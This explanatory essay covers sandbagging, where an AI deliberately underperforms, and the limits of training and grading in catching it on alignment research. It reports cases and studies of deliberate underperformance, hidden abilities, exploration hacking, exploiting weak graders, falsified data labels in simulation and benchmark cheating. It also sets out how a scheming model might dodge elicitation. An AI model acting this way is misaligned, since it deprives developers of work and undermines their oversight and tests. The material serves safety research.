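# Training AI models to full effort on work that no one can demonstrate or reliably grade

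## Deliberate underperformance and the two signals that training uses against it

In AI research, sandbagging is when a model deliberately performs below its ability. Developers first worried about it in safety testing, because a model that underperforms on a test of dangerous abilities looks safer than it is. They now also use models for research, including research on how to make later models safe. If a model holds back on this research, they lose work it could have done. Training corrects most poor performance, deliberate or not, by showing the model better work or rewarding it for better work. Both methods are less effective when people can neither produce better work nor reliably recognise it.

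Suppose a developer asks a capable model for ideas on how to test another model for deception. The model returns ten competent proposals, such as rephrasing the same question and looking for contradictions, or comparing the tested model's answers when it seems to be under observation with its answers when it doesn't. The capable model also has a much better idea, which it leaves out. A researcher who reads the proposals sees a list that a decent colleague could have written, and has no better list to compare it with.

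In a hypothetical example, a judge who knows everything, including which tests would work, scores work out of 100. The model would score 90 at full effort, meaning the best work it could produce if it were trying to do the task well, but the work it delivers would score 50. The best work a human expert or a trusted model can produce would score 60. A trusted model is one, usually weaker, that developers believe does not sandbag. No all-knowing judge exists, so the developer sees none of these scores.

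### Imitation and reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate demonstrations of good work. The developer collects pairs of a task *x* and a good response *y*, and training adjusts the model's weights to make *y* more probable given *x*. In symbols, it minimises −log π(*y* | *x*), averaged over the pairs, where π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives to that response. A language model writes a response piece by piece, so at each step it learns to predict what the demonstrator wrote next. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, an analysis by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, gives the example of training a model on chess moves by human experts. The model contributes nothing to that dataset, so it can't make the data worse by underperforming.

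Reinforcement learning (RL) does not need demonstrations, but it does need a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model. The developer samples several responses to the same task, the grader scores each one, and training makes the better-scored responses more likely. In a basic form of the method, each response *y* to a task *x* moves the weights in proportion to (*r* − *b*) ∇log π(*y* | *x*), where *r* is the response's score, *b* is the batch's average score, and the last term is the direction in which moving the weights makes *y* more probable. If eight lists of test ideas score between 45 and 55, the model shifts towards whatever earned the 55. If all eight score 50, every *r* − *b* is zero and the weights do not change. If a model keeps its 90-point idea out of every sample, RL cannot reinforce that idea. Researchers call this strategy exploration hacking.

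The source of the training data matters as much as the method. Redwood Research uses the term on-policy for data sampled from the model under training, and off-policy for data from humans or other models. Developers have good reasons to prefer on-policy data, since the model is often the cheapest source of good examples. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, became superhuman by learning from games that it generated itself. Models that write out a very long chain of reasoning before they answer are a similar case, because such chains are too expensive to get from anything but another model of that kind. But a model that may be holding back is a poor source of its own training data. In the example, the developer cannot solve this by switching to another source, because demonstrations only reach 60 and any output worth more than that has to come from the model itself.

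### Hidden ability and undeveloped ability

The model in the example hides an ability that it has. Redwood Research separates this from a model's failure to live up to its potential, where the model deliberately avoids learning something that training would otherwise have taught it. The example would be a case of this second kind if the model's best effort today reached only 50, cooperating with training would raise that to 90, and the model deliberately behaved in a way that prevented the improvement.

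Anyone who wants the research loses the same 40 points in both cases, but the cases differ a good deal for safety testing. A model that hides an ability could later use it against the people who failed to find it, whereas a model that never acquired the ability can't, and a test that scores that model at 50 is correct. Redwood Research accordingly associates hidden ability mainly with dangerous-capability tests and with models that monitor other models, and undeveloped ability with safety research and the production of training data. This emphasis seems right, but a model asked for research ideas could be hiding an ability or could lack it, and a developer who receives work worth 50 cannot tell which from the work. The remedies also differ. Elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability that it already has, may need only the right prompt or a small amount of training, but no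 prompt will produce an ability that the model never learned.

### Tasks that people can perform and tasks that they can check

In 2023, Joe Carlsmith proposed two hypotheses about how far training can rule out sandbagging. The more cautious one, "no sandbagging on performable tasks", is that if a model is capable of a task that people can already do, then, with rare exceptions, people can get the model to do it with existing training techniques. The bolder one, "no sandbagging on checkable tasks", extends this claim to any task whose completion people can verify, including many they cannot do themselves. He limits the bolder hypothesis to models that are not wildly superhuman.

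Carlsmith gives the example of a computer that no human knows how to hack and that displays a blue banana only if it has been hacked. A model is able to hack it but is strongly averse to doing so. People can easily see whether it has succeeded, but they have no example of a successful hack to show the model.

One argument for the bolder hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, and the check supplies a signal that pushes the model to reveal it. Carlsmith quotes an exchange about spies on the Manhattan Project, who did good physics to keep their jobs while still serving Moscow. Their supervisors' praise did not rewire their brains, but each training step slightly changes whatever in the model produced the behaviour, and that may be hard for a model to resist. One argument against the hypothesis is that if the model shows only failed attempts, and nobody knows what a successful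 one involves, training has no success to reward.

One reply is that the model cannot be sure which tasks people know how to do. If it fails on purpose at a task they can demonstrate, they can train it on the demonstration, which may also change the motives it was protecting. So it might do best to cooperate widely. Carlsmith accepts this reply but points out that the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of training, would then be preventing the sandbagging. He left the bolder hypothesis open.

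The two conditions, whether people can demonstrate a task and whether they can check it, give four kinds of task.

| | People can check the result | People cannot reliably check the result |
|---|---|---|
| People can demonstrate the task | Routine programming with a thorough set of tests. Both SFT and RL have a signal. | An honest expert's review of a very long technical document. SFT has a signal; RL has a poor one. |
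| People cannot demonstrate the task | The blue-banana computer. RL has a signal, provided that the model ever produces a success. | Ideas for alignment research better than any that people have had. Neither has a dependable signal. |

The top right cell contains few tasks, since people who can do a task can usually judge an attempt at it. The review belongs there because a developer may have reason to trust the expert who wrote it, but be unable to tell from the text of another review whether its author deliberately left out a flaw.

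Carlsmith's example for the bottom right cell is research ideas. He imagines a misaligned model that could generate many ideas useful for alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) but is not motivated to. People cannot check which ideas will work. They can train the model to produce ideas that look good to them, but this is not the same as training it to produce ideas that work, and the model may not use its full ability.

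Where a task falls depends on the level of work in question. People often write research proposals and grade them with some success, so both signals exist for work up to about 60 in the example. They become unreliable between 60 and 90, the range the developer most wants. The boundary can also move, because Carlsmith counts work as checkable if many people could verify it with time, money and help from AI systems. If training secures honest effort on the tasks that people can check today, models can help check further tasks, and the process can repeat, though he does not claim that it reaches everything.

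### What it means to be capable

Both hypotheses concern a model that is "capable of" a task, and an obvious objection is that this wording may make them circular. Researchers often establish that a model can do something by fine-tuning it briefly and checking whether it then succeeds. If "capable" is defined this way, the hypotheses claim only that training can get a model to do whatever training can get it to do, which is true but gives a developer no information.

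The solution is to define ability without reference to training. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives an informal definition of this kind. A model *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A prompt is reasonable if it does not itself supply the capability. For translating single words from French, an instruction to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but a prompt that contains a French–English dictionary is not. A capability is *hidden* from a developer if the model possesses it but the developer does not know a reasonable prompt that makes the model exhibit it.

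Under this definition, the hypotheses could turn out to be false, because a model might do excellent work under one prompt while every attempt to train it to do the same work under other prompts fails. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues built models that perform well only when the prompt contains a password, then tried to recover that performance without it. The definition also covers a model with motives of its own, if it does its best work under a prompt that persuades it that nobody will train on the answer.

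The definition has two limits that matter for research ideas. First, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, a developer can prove that a model has an ability by finding the right prompt, but can't prove that it lacks one, however many prompts fail. Second, the definition assumes that someone can recognise a high-quality response. That is easy for code or arithmetic, but a developer looking for ideas about detecting deception might find the prompt that draws out the 90-point answer and fail to notice.

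### Evidence from current models

Nearly everything so far describes what a model could do. There is little direct evidence that current models hold back on purpose without being instructed to. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026) states that current models do not appear to sabotage research on their own, though some have shown signs of covert underperformance.

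METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, released the MALT dataset in October 2025. It holds 10,919 records of 21 models working on software and research tasks. METR's staff searched existing runs for unprompted sandbagging and found none, but they found 32 runs in which a model gave up with ample resources left. In one, after using about half of its token allowance, the model said it could not reach the required 90% accuracy on a task that other models and humans had completed. METR warns that such behaviour can have entirely benign causes, and giving up early is a fairly common fault even in models that are trying. The explicit sandbagging in the dataset, such as a model planning to "make some reasoning errors", comes from runs in which METR had told the model to behave that way.

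In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested four of Anthropic's Claude models as research agents inside simulated AI companies. AISI found no sabotage that it had not set up itself, and the two newest models almost never refused to help. All four could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when AISI asked them to, so they may behave differently elsewhere. AISI's graders also looked for sabotage in the record of the work, which may show nothing wrong if a model lists passable ideas and leaves out the best one.

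Results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are more mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another round of AISI's tests, which again found no unprompted sabotage of safety research and very few refusals. It also reports a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, that simulated a study of AI model welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 baseline runs, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. This is research misconduct, though in simulation, and it was frequent in the older model. It still differs from withholding effort, because a checker can compare a false label with the data. Apollo cautions that Astra's outputs often showed awareness of being tested, which makes its low rate weak evidence of good behaviour.

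For sandbagging itself, OpenAI tested only whether Astra could do it when instructed, and concluded that the company would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably. OpenAI adds that monitoring only a model's actions could not conclusively establish whether poor safety research was deliberate or due to a lack of ability. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, as "very worried" that Astra is sandbagging on safety tasks it does not like. The article reports no measurement to support his concern, and it is hard to see how one could be made without an independent estimate of how good Astra's safety work could get.

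## Why research ideas and alignment research are hard to demonstrate and to grade

To estimate independently how good a model's research could get, people need either better work to compare it with or a grade they have reason to trust. Some steps of a research project offer one or both, and others offer neither.

Suppose again that a developer wants to know whether a model deceives its users. Researchers first choose a question, such as whether the model lies more when it believes nobody is checking. They then propose a method, such as asking the same things with and without signs of observation. To run the experiment, they write code, query the model thousands of times and count the lies. Finally, they interpret the counts. If the two sets of answers match, the model may be honest, or it may have recognised the test both times.

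*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) separates crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, even if they can't specify how. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement of it is systematically flawed. Running experiments is mostly crisp, but the other steps of research are mostly fuzzy, and in alignment research they are often hard to supervise as well.

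| Step | Can anyone show better work? | How soon can people score it? | How reliable is the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Experienced researchers, up to their own level | Often after years, when the field sees where the question led | Low |
| Proposing a method | Experts, up to their own level | In minutes from the text, or in weeks to months from a trial | Low from the text, better after a trial |
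| Running experiments | Usually, including trusted models for routine parts | Minutes to days | High for whether the code works, lower for details of design |
| Interpreting results | Experts, on familiar kinds of evidence | When later work confirms or contradicts the conclusion | Low where no later test is safe or possible |

A wrong verdict on the first step can last a long time. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon it. A grader in 1880 would probably have marked down a proposal that assumed there was no aether.

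Running experiments also involves some judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a research agent that reveals a test's purpose to the model being tested by naming a file "scheming_test.py". The code would still run and produce numbers, but they would mean little.

### Why demonstrations run out

No human can write the 90-point demonstration that the developer in the running example most wants. Good demonstrations are also scarce below that level, because the ones a developer can collect are rarely an expert's best work. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), three Stanford researchers had 49 specialists in natural language processing each write up one research idea. The specialists spent 5.5 hours on average, and 37 of them thought of the idea on the spot. On average, they ranked it in about the top 43% of ideas they had worked on before. A model trained on write-ups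 like these would learn to imitate experts' middling ideas.

A model's best way of working may also differ from a person's. Redwood Research describes a model that is trained to imitate human hackers and fails, but might still be able to hack if it broke the task into different parts or reasoned about it in its own way. Research leaves plenty of room for such differences. For example, an agent can reread and edit a paper hundreds of times in a few hours, which no human author does. Redwood Research concludes that a scheming model could hold back specifically on the parts of a task where an AI-specific approach helps. Human demonstrations would not correct this, because they don't contain the better approach.

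Writing down the reasoning also takes effort. The idea write-ups in the Stanford study averaged about 900 words and described what the writer settled on. A full demonstration for a model that reasons at length would also need the false starts, the rejected alternatives and the reasons for rejecting them. Researchers seldom record these, and published papers mostly omit them. A model trained to imitate papers therefore learns what finished research looks like, but much less about how to produce it.

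### Scoring an idea from its description

Scoring a written idea takes much less work than producing a demonstration. The 79 reviewers in the Stanford study averaged 32 minutes per review. To measure agreement, the researchers randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick out the top and bottom quarter of ideas, and checked how often the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

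By the same measure, reviewers agree more about finished papers. Agreement was 66.0% in a 2021 consistency experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 71.9% for papers on language models submitted in 2024 to ICLR, another such conference. The Stanford researchers think the difference most likely comes from judging ideas without seeing results. Their reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with scores for excitement (0.85) and barely with scores for feasibility (0.10).

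Reviewers' agreement is modest even for finished papers. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two separate committees. According to the summary in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again.

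Replacing the reviewers with models did not help in 2024, when the best model judge in the Stanford study matched the human verdicts 53.3% of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that model judges still vary substantially between tasks. It also cites evidence that, compared with expert reviews, model-written reviews focus on technical validity and neglect novelty, which is much of what a developer wants from a research idea.

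More reviewers per idea would average out some of this disagreement, but would not correct a mistake that most reviewers share. The only way to find such a mistake is to try the ideas.

### The same ideas before and after a trial

The same three researchers did this in a follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). They recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them one idea from the earlier study. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated the other 24. Participants spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their projects and wrote short papers on them. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

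| Average score, 1–10 | Human ideas: before trial | Human ideas: after trial | AI ideas: before trial | AI ideas: after trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas led on all four measures before the trial and trailed on all four after it. With so few projects, the final difference could be chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell further than the other group's, and that difference is statistically significant on every measure.

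One AI idea shows how a proposal can score higher than the resulting project deserves. The idea was to have language models play roles from different cultures and native speakers rate the results. A reviewer of the proposal singled out the use of native speakers as a potential major contribution. The person carrying out the project replaced them with automatic scoring, and a later reviewer criticised the lack of human evaluation. Five other AI ideas also had their human evaluations replaced with automatic scoring, but removing all six from the analysis did not change the conclusions. More often, reviewers noticed weak baselines, poor metrics or high running costs only once they could see an experiment.

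Scores given before the trial also poorly predicted which ideas would do well. For overall quality, their correlation with the later scores was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. Small samples and noisy reviews would weaken the correlation even if reviewers had some foresight, so these numbers do not prove that reviewers lacked it. All the ideas concerned prompting techniques, and a current model's ideas might hold up better than those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The reviewers' difficulty is less likely to have gone away, since experts still have to judge proposals without seeing results.

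If a developer had used the early scores as rewards, training would have favoured whatever made the AI ideas attractive on paper. A sandbagging model could also exploit such a grader by submitting an idea that reads well but that it expects to fail.

Waiting for the trial gives a better score, but it is expensive and slow. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, or about $2,700 per idea before computing and reviewing costs. Scoring one batch of eight ideas this way would cost more than $21,000 and take up to three months, and RL normally uses many batches. Agents could lower the cost by carrying out the projects, if they can do the whole job.

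### Agents on unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credit for computing. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

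The agents handled the engineering almost entirely on their own. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical faults they met. Their opening hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' early approaches. But the agents did badly at interpreting results and deciding what to try next. The agent working on personas had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agent working on tables tried a few signals, found that none worked and argued that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called the inference "a huge leap".

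Both agents could also ask other models for reviews, and those reviews identified many of the faults that the authors later found. In about fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewing process never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and never started again with a different approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if a model judges research better than it produces it, its judgments could supply a reward for RL. They also point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

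Both runs ended with less than half of the model budget spent. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this to a poor sense of how much an agent can do in the time available. This is plausible, but a model that was withholding effort could leave much the same record. They also found five cases in the logs where helper agents had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, and none reached the final papers.

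The evidence is thin in other ways. The study covered only two questions, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and some of the team had already argued that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon. A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced most of the failures, but the study did not run the same test on any later model. The design is more convincing as a way of grading, because an author who has spent months on a question is hard to impress with a fluent paper. But such graders exist only for questions that someone has already worked on, and they may still miss an answer much better than their own.

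### Alignment failures with a benchmark

Some alignment research needs no such expert, because other people have already built tests for the problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, used ten failures that already had tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated belief even when it is false) and complying with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training).

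For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. It could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or see the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

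(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that rises from 0.40 to 0.70 has closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 0.33 but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent could not succeed by improving on only one benchmark. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general ability did not count.

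The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top-ranked methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents never saw. Methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every comparison they reduced the bad behaviour in open-ended simulated conversations. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely fitted the tests.

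Twenty-eight human researchers, each with up to eight hours, proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human method on all seven. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the humans could not. The agents' figure is also somewhat inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

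Most methods trained the small model on its own outputs, selected or labelled by simple rules, so a good score largely made up for the lack of better work to imitate. Nobody had reason to think that the small models were holding back, but the agents might have been, even though they beat the humans. A developer who suspected this could at least use the benchmark score as a reward in RL. The score would still need protection from cheating. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier result.

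### Alignment research without a benchmark

The study shows that people can score a proposed method and the experiments that test it once someone has chosen the failure and built a good measure of it, as humans had done before the agents started. Chen and colleagues exclude harder problems such as eliciting a model's latent knowledge, which means getting it to report what it knows when nobody can check the answer. They also note that new or rare failures have no benchmarks, and that some failures may appear only during days of independent work, which would make each score slow and expensive to obtain.

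A problem's topic does not determine whether work on it can be reliably graded. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reported that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents could work on this problem because humans had already defined a measure of success. It is still hard to judge whether a measure captures what people care about.

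For alignment, this judgement is unusually hard to check. Developers can usually measure the capabilities they want directly, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that nobody can safely measure alignment that way, because it would mean putting an advanced model where it could do serious harm and watching what it does. Researchers instead rely on proxies, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal. In most sciences later results expose a bad judgement, but in alignment the result that exposes it might be a misaligned model already in use.

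Some recent evidence suggests that proxies can miss what matters. After the cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment that severe. That failure is now easier to score because Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour, but it added them only because the failure had already happened.

Research results are also hard to grade in combination. Suppose ten papers each give some evidence that the next model is safe. If all ten rest on the same mistaken assumption, they may be worth little more than one, and a reviewer who checks them individually may find nothing wrong. Bowkis and colleagues make this argument about agents that are not attempting sabotage. A model that was attempting it could leave out the one observation that connects the papers.

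Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a reason for more optimism, which is that automated researchers could do a huge amount of empirical work on evaluation methods, including ways to detect scheming and to predict how training on some tasks affects behaviour on others. Much of that work would be easier to score than the research it is meant to help evaluate. How much it would help depends on whether methods that work where people know the right answer also work where they don't.

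## What imitating demonstrations guarantees, and where the guarantee ends

When people can produce good examples of research, training a model to imitate those examples can correct sandbagging, even if nobody can grade what the model writes. Both the correction and its limits follow from the loss that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises.

### How the guarantee follows from the training method

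SFT minimises −log π(*y* | *x*) on text that the demonstrator wrote, so a model cannot weaken the training data by holding back.

To see what this achieves, write *p* for the demonstrator's probabilities. On a given task, the average loss (the quantity that training minimises) is the sum of two terms:

average loss = H(*p*) + KL(*p* ‖ π)

H(*p*), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the demonstrator is, and training cannot change it. KL(*p* ‖ π), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the demonstrator's, and is zero only when the two are identical. If training reduces it to zero, the model gives each response as often as the demonstrator does, so their average scores are the same. This is true for any scoring method, including the all-knowing judge in the running example, whose scores nobody can see.

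In practice, training leaves some KL divergence between the model's responses and the demonstrations. If both are scored from 0 to 100, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference between their average scores to 100 × √(KL/2), so a divergence of 0.02 allows a difference of at most 10 points. But the divergence covers the whole response, so small mismatches at each word add up, and for a long research proposal the limit may be too loose to be useful.

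A model may also be unable to imitate the demonstrations. Redwood Research therefore puts the guarantee at the lower of two levels:

performance after training ≥ min(quality of the demonstrations, level the model can reach by imitating them)

In Redwood Research's chess example, suppose a model is trained to imitate grandmasters' moves. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster after training, it probably lacked the ability to play at that level. If it now plays as well as a grandmaster, it may have been capable of superhuman play all along, since a superhuman model trained to imitate these moves would also play at grandmaster level.

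The guarantee holds only if the tasks in use resemble the training tasks, because a model could learn to perform well only on the kind of task that developers have demonstrations for. Training must also reduce the loss. Roger (2025), in *Eliciting the capabilities of scheming LLMs*, argues that a model has a good deal of control over what it writes but little over how training changes its weights, though he thinks a sufficiently smart model might find ways to stop the loss from falling. In a post about the password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt add that a model might eventually tell its own text from a demonstrator's by noticing its own errors. SFT measures the loss only on the demonstrator's text, so such a model could predict good work accurately during training and still produce worse work when it generates its own text.

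Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee covers the model's output, not its motives. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a model can go along with training by predicting the demonstrations as well as it can, and training may then barely change its motives.

### The points above the demonstrations

In the running example, SFT on demonstrations worth 60 raises the model's work from 50 to 60, if the model can imitate them. The model's full effort would be worth 90, but the developer cannot tell this from the result, because a model whose best possible work was worth 60 would also end up at 60.

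Imitation can also make a model worse, because it guarantees only that the model will do about as well as the demonstrations, not as well as it did before. If the demonstrations score 60 and the model had been delivering 70, close imitation would bring it down to about 60. A developer with a reliable grader would notice the drop and stop. Without one, the developer can't tell whether the model started at 50 or at 70, or therefore whether the training helps.

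The figure of 60 is optimistic, because the demonstrations a developer can collect are rarely experts' best work. Suppose the developer collects equal numbers of write-ups worth 30, 40, 50 and 60. Training on all of them would guarantee only 45, which is less than the model already delivers. Training on only the best quarter would guarantee 60, but someone has to identify that quarter. The reviewers in the Stanford study of research ideas agreed on such choices only slightly more often than they would have by chance. A filter that did no better than guessing would leave the average at 45.

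To know that demonstrations are high-quality, a developer usually needs a way to check them. The main exception is work by an expert the developer already trusts, but training on that work guarantees only the expert's typical level.

### Abilities locked behind a password

The main experimental test of the guarantee is the 2024 study of password-locked models. Researchers know of few natural cases of hidden ability, so Greenblatt and colleagues created some. They took a strong model and a much weaker one, and trained a copy of the strong model on two sets of examples together:

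{(*x*, *y*) : *y* written by the weak model} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, *y*) : *y* written by the strong model}

The copy learned to answer like the strong model when the password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared both before and after the problem, and like the weak model otherwise. Most of the examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, so the copy could not treat just any odd sentence as the signal. The researchers had also trained the weak model to imitate the strong one, so that the weak model made a real attempt at each task.

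The locks worked well. One locked model solved about 3% of math problems without the password and roughly 45% with it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to unlock a model with solved examples, simple jailbreaks and guesses at the password, but only prompts very close to the real password helped. They then fine-tuned the locked models on demonstrations, without using the password.

| Task | Locked model | Source of demonstrations | Demonstrations needed |
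|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (3,837 problems) | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | GPT-4 | Often one, to recover most of the hidden performance |
| Mathematics (12,500 problems from the MATH dataset) | DeepSeek 7B, mathematics version | GPT-4 | Often one, to recover most of the hidden performance |
| Explaining the fault in a piece of code (3,726 problems) | DeepSeek 7B, coding version | Reference explanations by GPT-4 | Few, but a large gap remained |
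| Multiple-choice questions (15,439 from the MMLU dataset) | Mistral 7B | Correct answers | A few hundred |
| Applying a chain of simple functions to four digits | A very small model | Correct answers | Few, though more if the lock dated from the start of training |

Such small numbers of demonstrations make sense if the model already knows how to solve the problems and training only switches it from one way of answering to the other. A full worked solution is strong evidence of which way the developer wants it to answer. The letter of a correct answer gives much less evidence (at most two bits if there are four options), which probably explains why the multiple-choice questions needed hundreds of demonstrations.

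A lock added by brief fine-tuning may be superficial and therefore easy to remove with more fine-tuning. To test this on the digit task, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models with the lock in place from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many demonstrations as unlocking models that were locked afterwards, but it still worked.

### Where demonstrations fell short

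The researchers also fine-tuned the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, a model that often gets the problems wrong. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but worse, often far worse, than they were with the password, and more demonstrations did not help. This result resembles the research case more closely than the headline results do, because a developer who wants research ideas worth 90 has only teachers who are worse than the student. In the headline results, the teacher was GPT-4, a much stronger model than the ones it taught.

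Greenblatt and colleagues think that the locked models beat Llama 7B because they could not copy all of its mistakes. This would be a case of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers outperforms its teacher. In a further experiment, the researchers trained some locked models to imitate a middling model under a second password, then fine-tuned them on that model's answers. These locked models matched the middling model's level more closely and more quickly. A capable model that can write convincingly mediocre research might likewise settle near 60 when trained on 60-point research ideas, rather than surpass them as a developer might hope.

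Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The study argued that the Llama results weaken what such a test can establish.

The code explanations fell short for a different reason. The demonstrations were good, but the locked model had trouble imitating them. Its performance with the password came from a model improved through RL, which had learned a better way to do the task than imitating the reference explanations could teach. When the researchers fine-tuned on that model's own explanations instead, performance almost fully recovered. A developer facing real sandbagging cannot do this, because those explanations are the work the model is withholding.

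Explaining faults is also the closest of the five tasks to work that people struggle to grade. The explanations could be graded here only because GPT-4 had introduced each fault and recorded what was wrong. An automatic measure compared the model's explanation with GPT-4's and counted it as correct if the two were similar enough in meaning. That comparison isn't possible for a research paper with an unknown flaw, because nobody has a reference explanation.

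### Training on one locked ability and recovering another

Unlocking a model on one kind of problem often unlocked it on others. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models on 512 demonstrations from a single area, such as algebra or biology, and tested them on the other areas. This worked as well as using demonstrations from every area in mathematics, and usually nearly as well on the multiple-choice questions, though the result varied by subject. Training on one area still worked when each area had its own password, although those locks were weaker to begin with.

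They also locked one model on both code and mathematics. According to Roger, fine-tuning it on mathematics raised its mathematics score to about 30%, and fine-tuning it on code alone raised that score to close to 28%.

Roger notes that the result depends on the model being unable to guess which areas the developer will train on. If a model knows that developers have good demonstrations for code but not for mathematics, it can do its best on code and hold back on mathematics, and training on code then changes nothing. This condition matters a great deal for research, because a model could easily guess that developers have plenty of demonstrations for routine programming and few for new ideas in alignment research.

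On two of four tasks, fine-tuning password-locked models on a few of the weak model's bad answers slightly improved performance. Those answers contained nothing better to imitate, so the training must have partly broken the lock by accident. The effect was too small to explain the main results, but Roger and Greenblatt list it among the reasons that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag deliberately.

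### Rewards after low-quality demonstrations

In another set of experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that a developer has only poor demonstrations but can recognise a correct answer. The locked models at first answered like the weak model, and RL had to improve their answers using a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

In expert iteration, the model answered 640 problems in each of 50 rounds, and after each round the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 answers. Iterated DPO (direct preference optimisation) ran for 12 rounds. In each, the model gave two answers to each of about 1,100 problems, and training made the better answer of each pair more likely.

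Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and explaining faults if the weak answers were good enough to start from. They did worse on math when the model had learned to imitate Pythia 1B, a small model that is very bad at math. When the model had learned to imitate random text, RL recovered nothing.

This pattern arises because training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model has sampled one. If one answer in a hundred is correct, a round of 640 answers contains about six correct ones. If only one in a million is correct, all 50 rounds together have about a 3% chance of producing even one.

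Demonstrations and rewards worked better together. Fine-tuning on a few middling demonstrations first often let RL reach high performance in fewer steps. This suggests that demonstrations worth 60 could give the model a decent starting point, and rewards could then take it past the limit on imitation. But the rewards in these runs came from a reliable check of correctness. When the researchers replaced the tests for code with ratings from GPT-3.5, the model learned faster at first, but its performance eventually declined because the highest-rated answers were not always correct.

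### What a password-locked model leaves out

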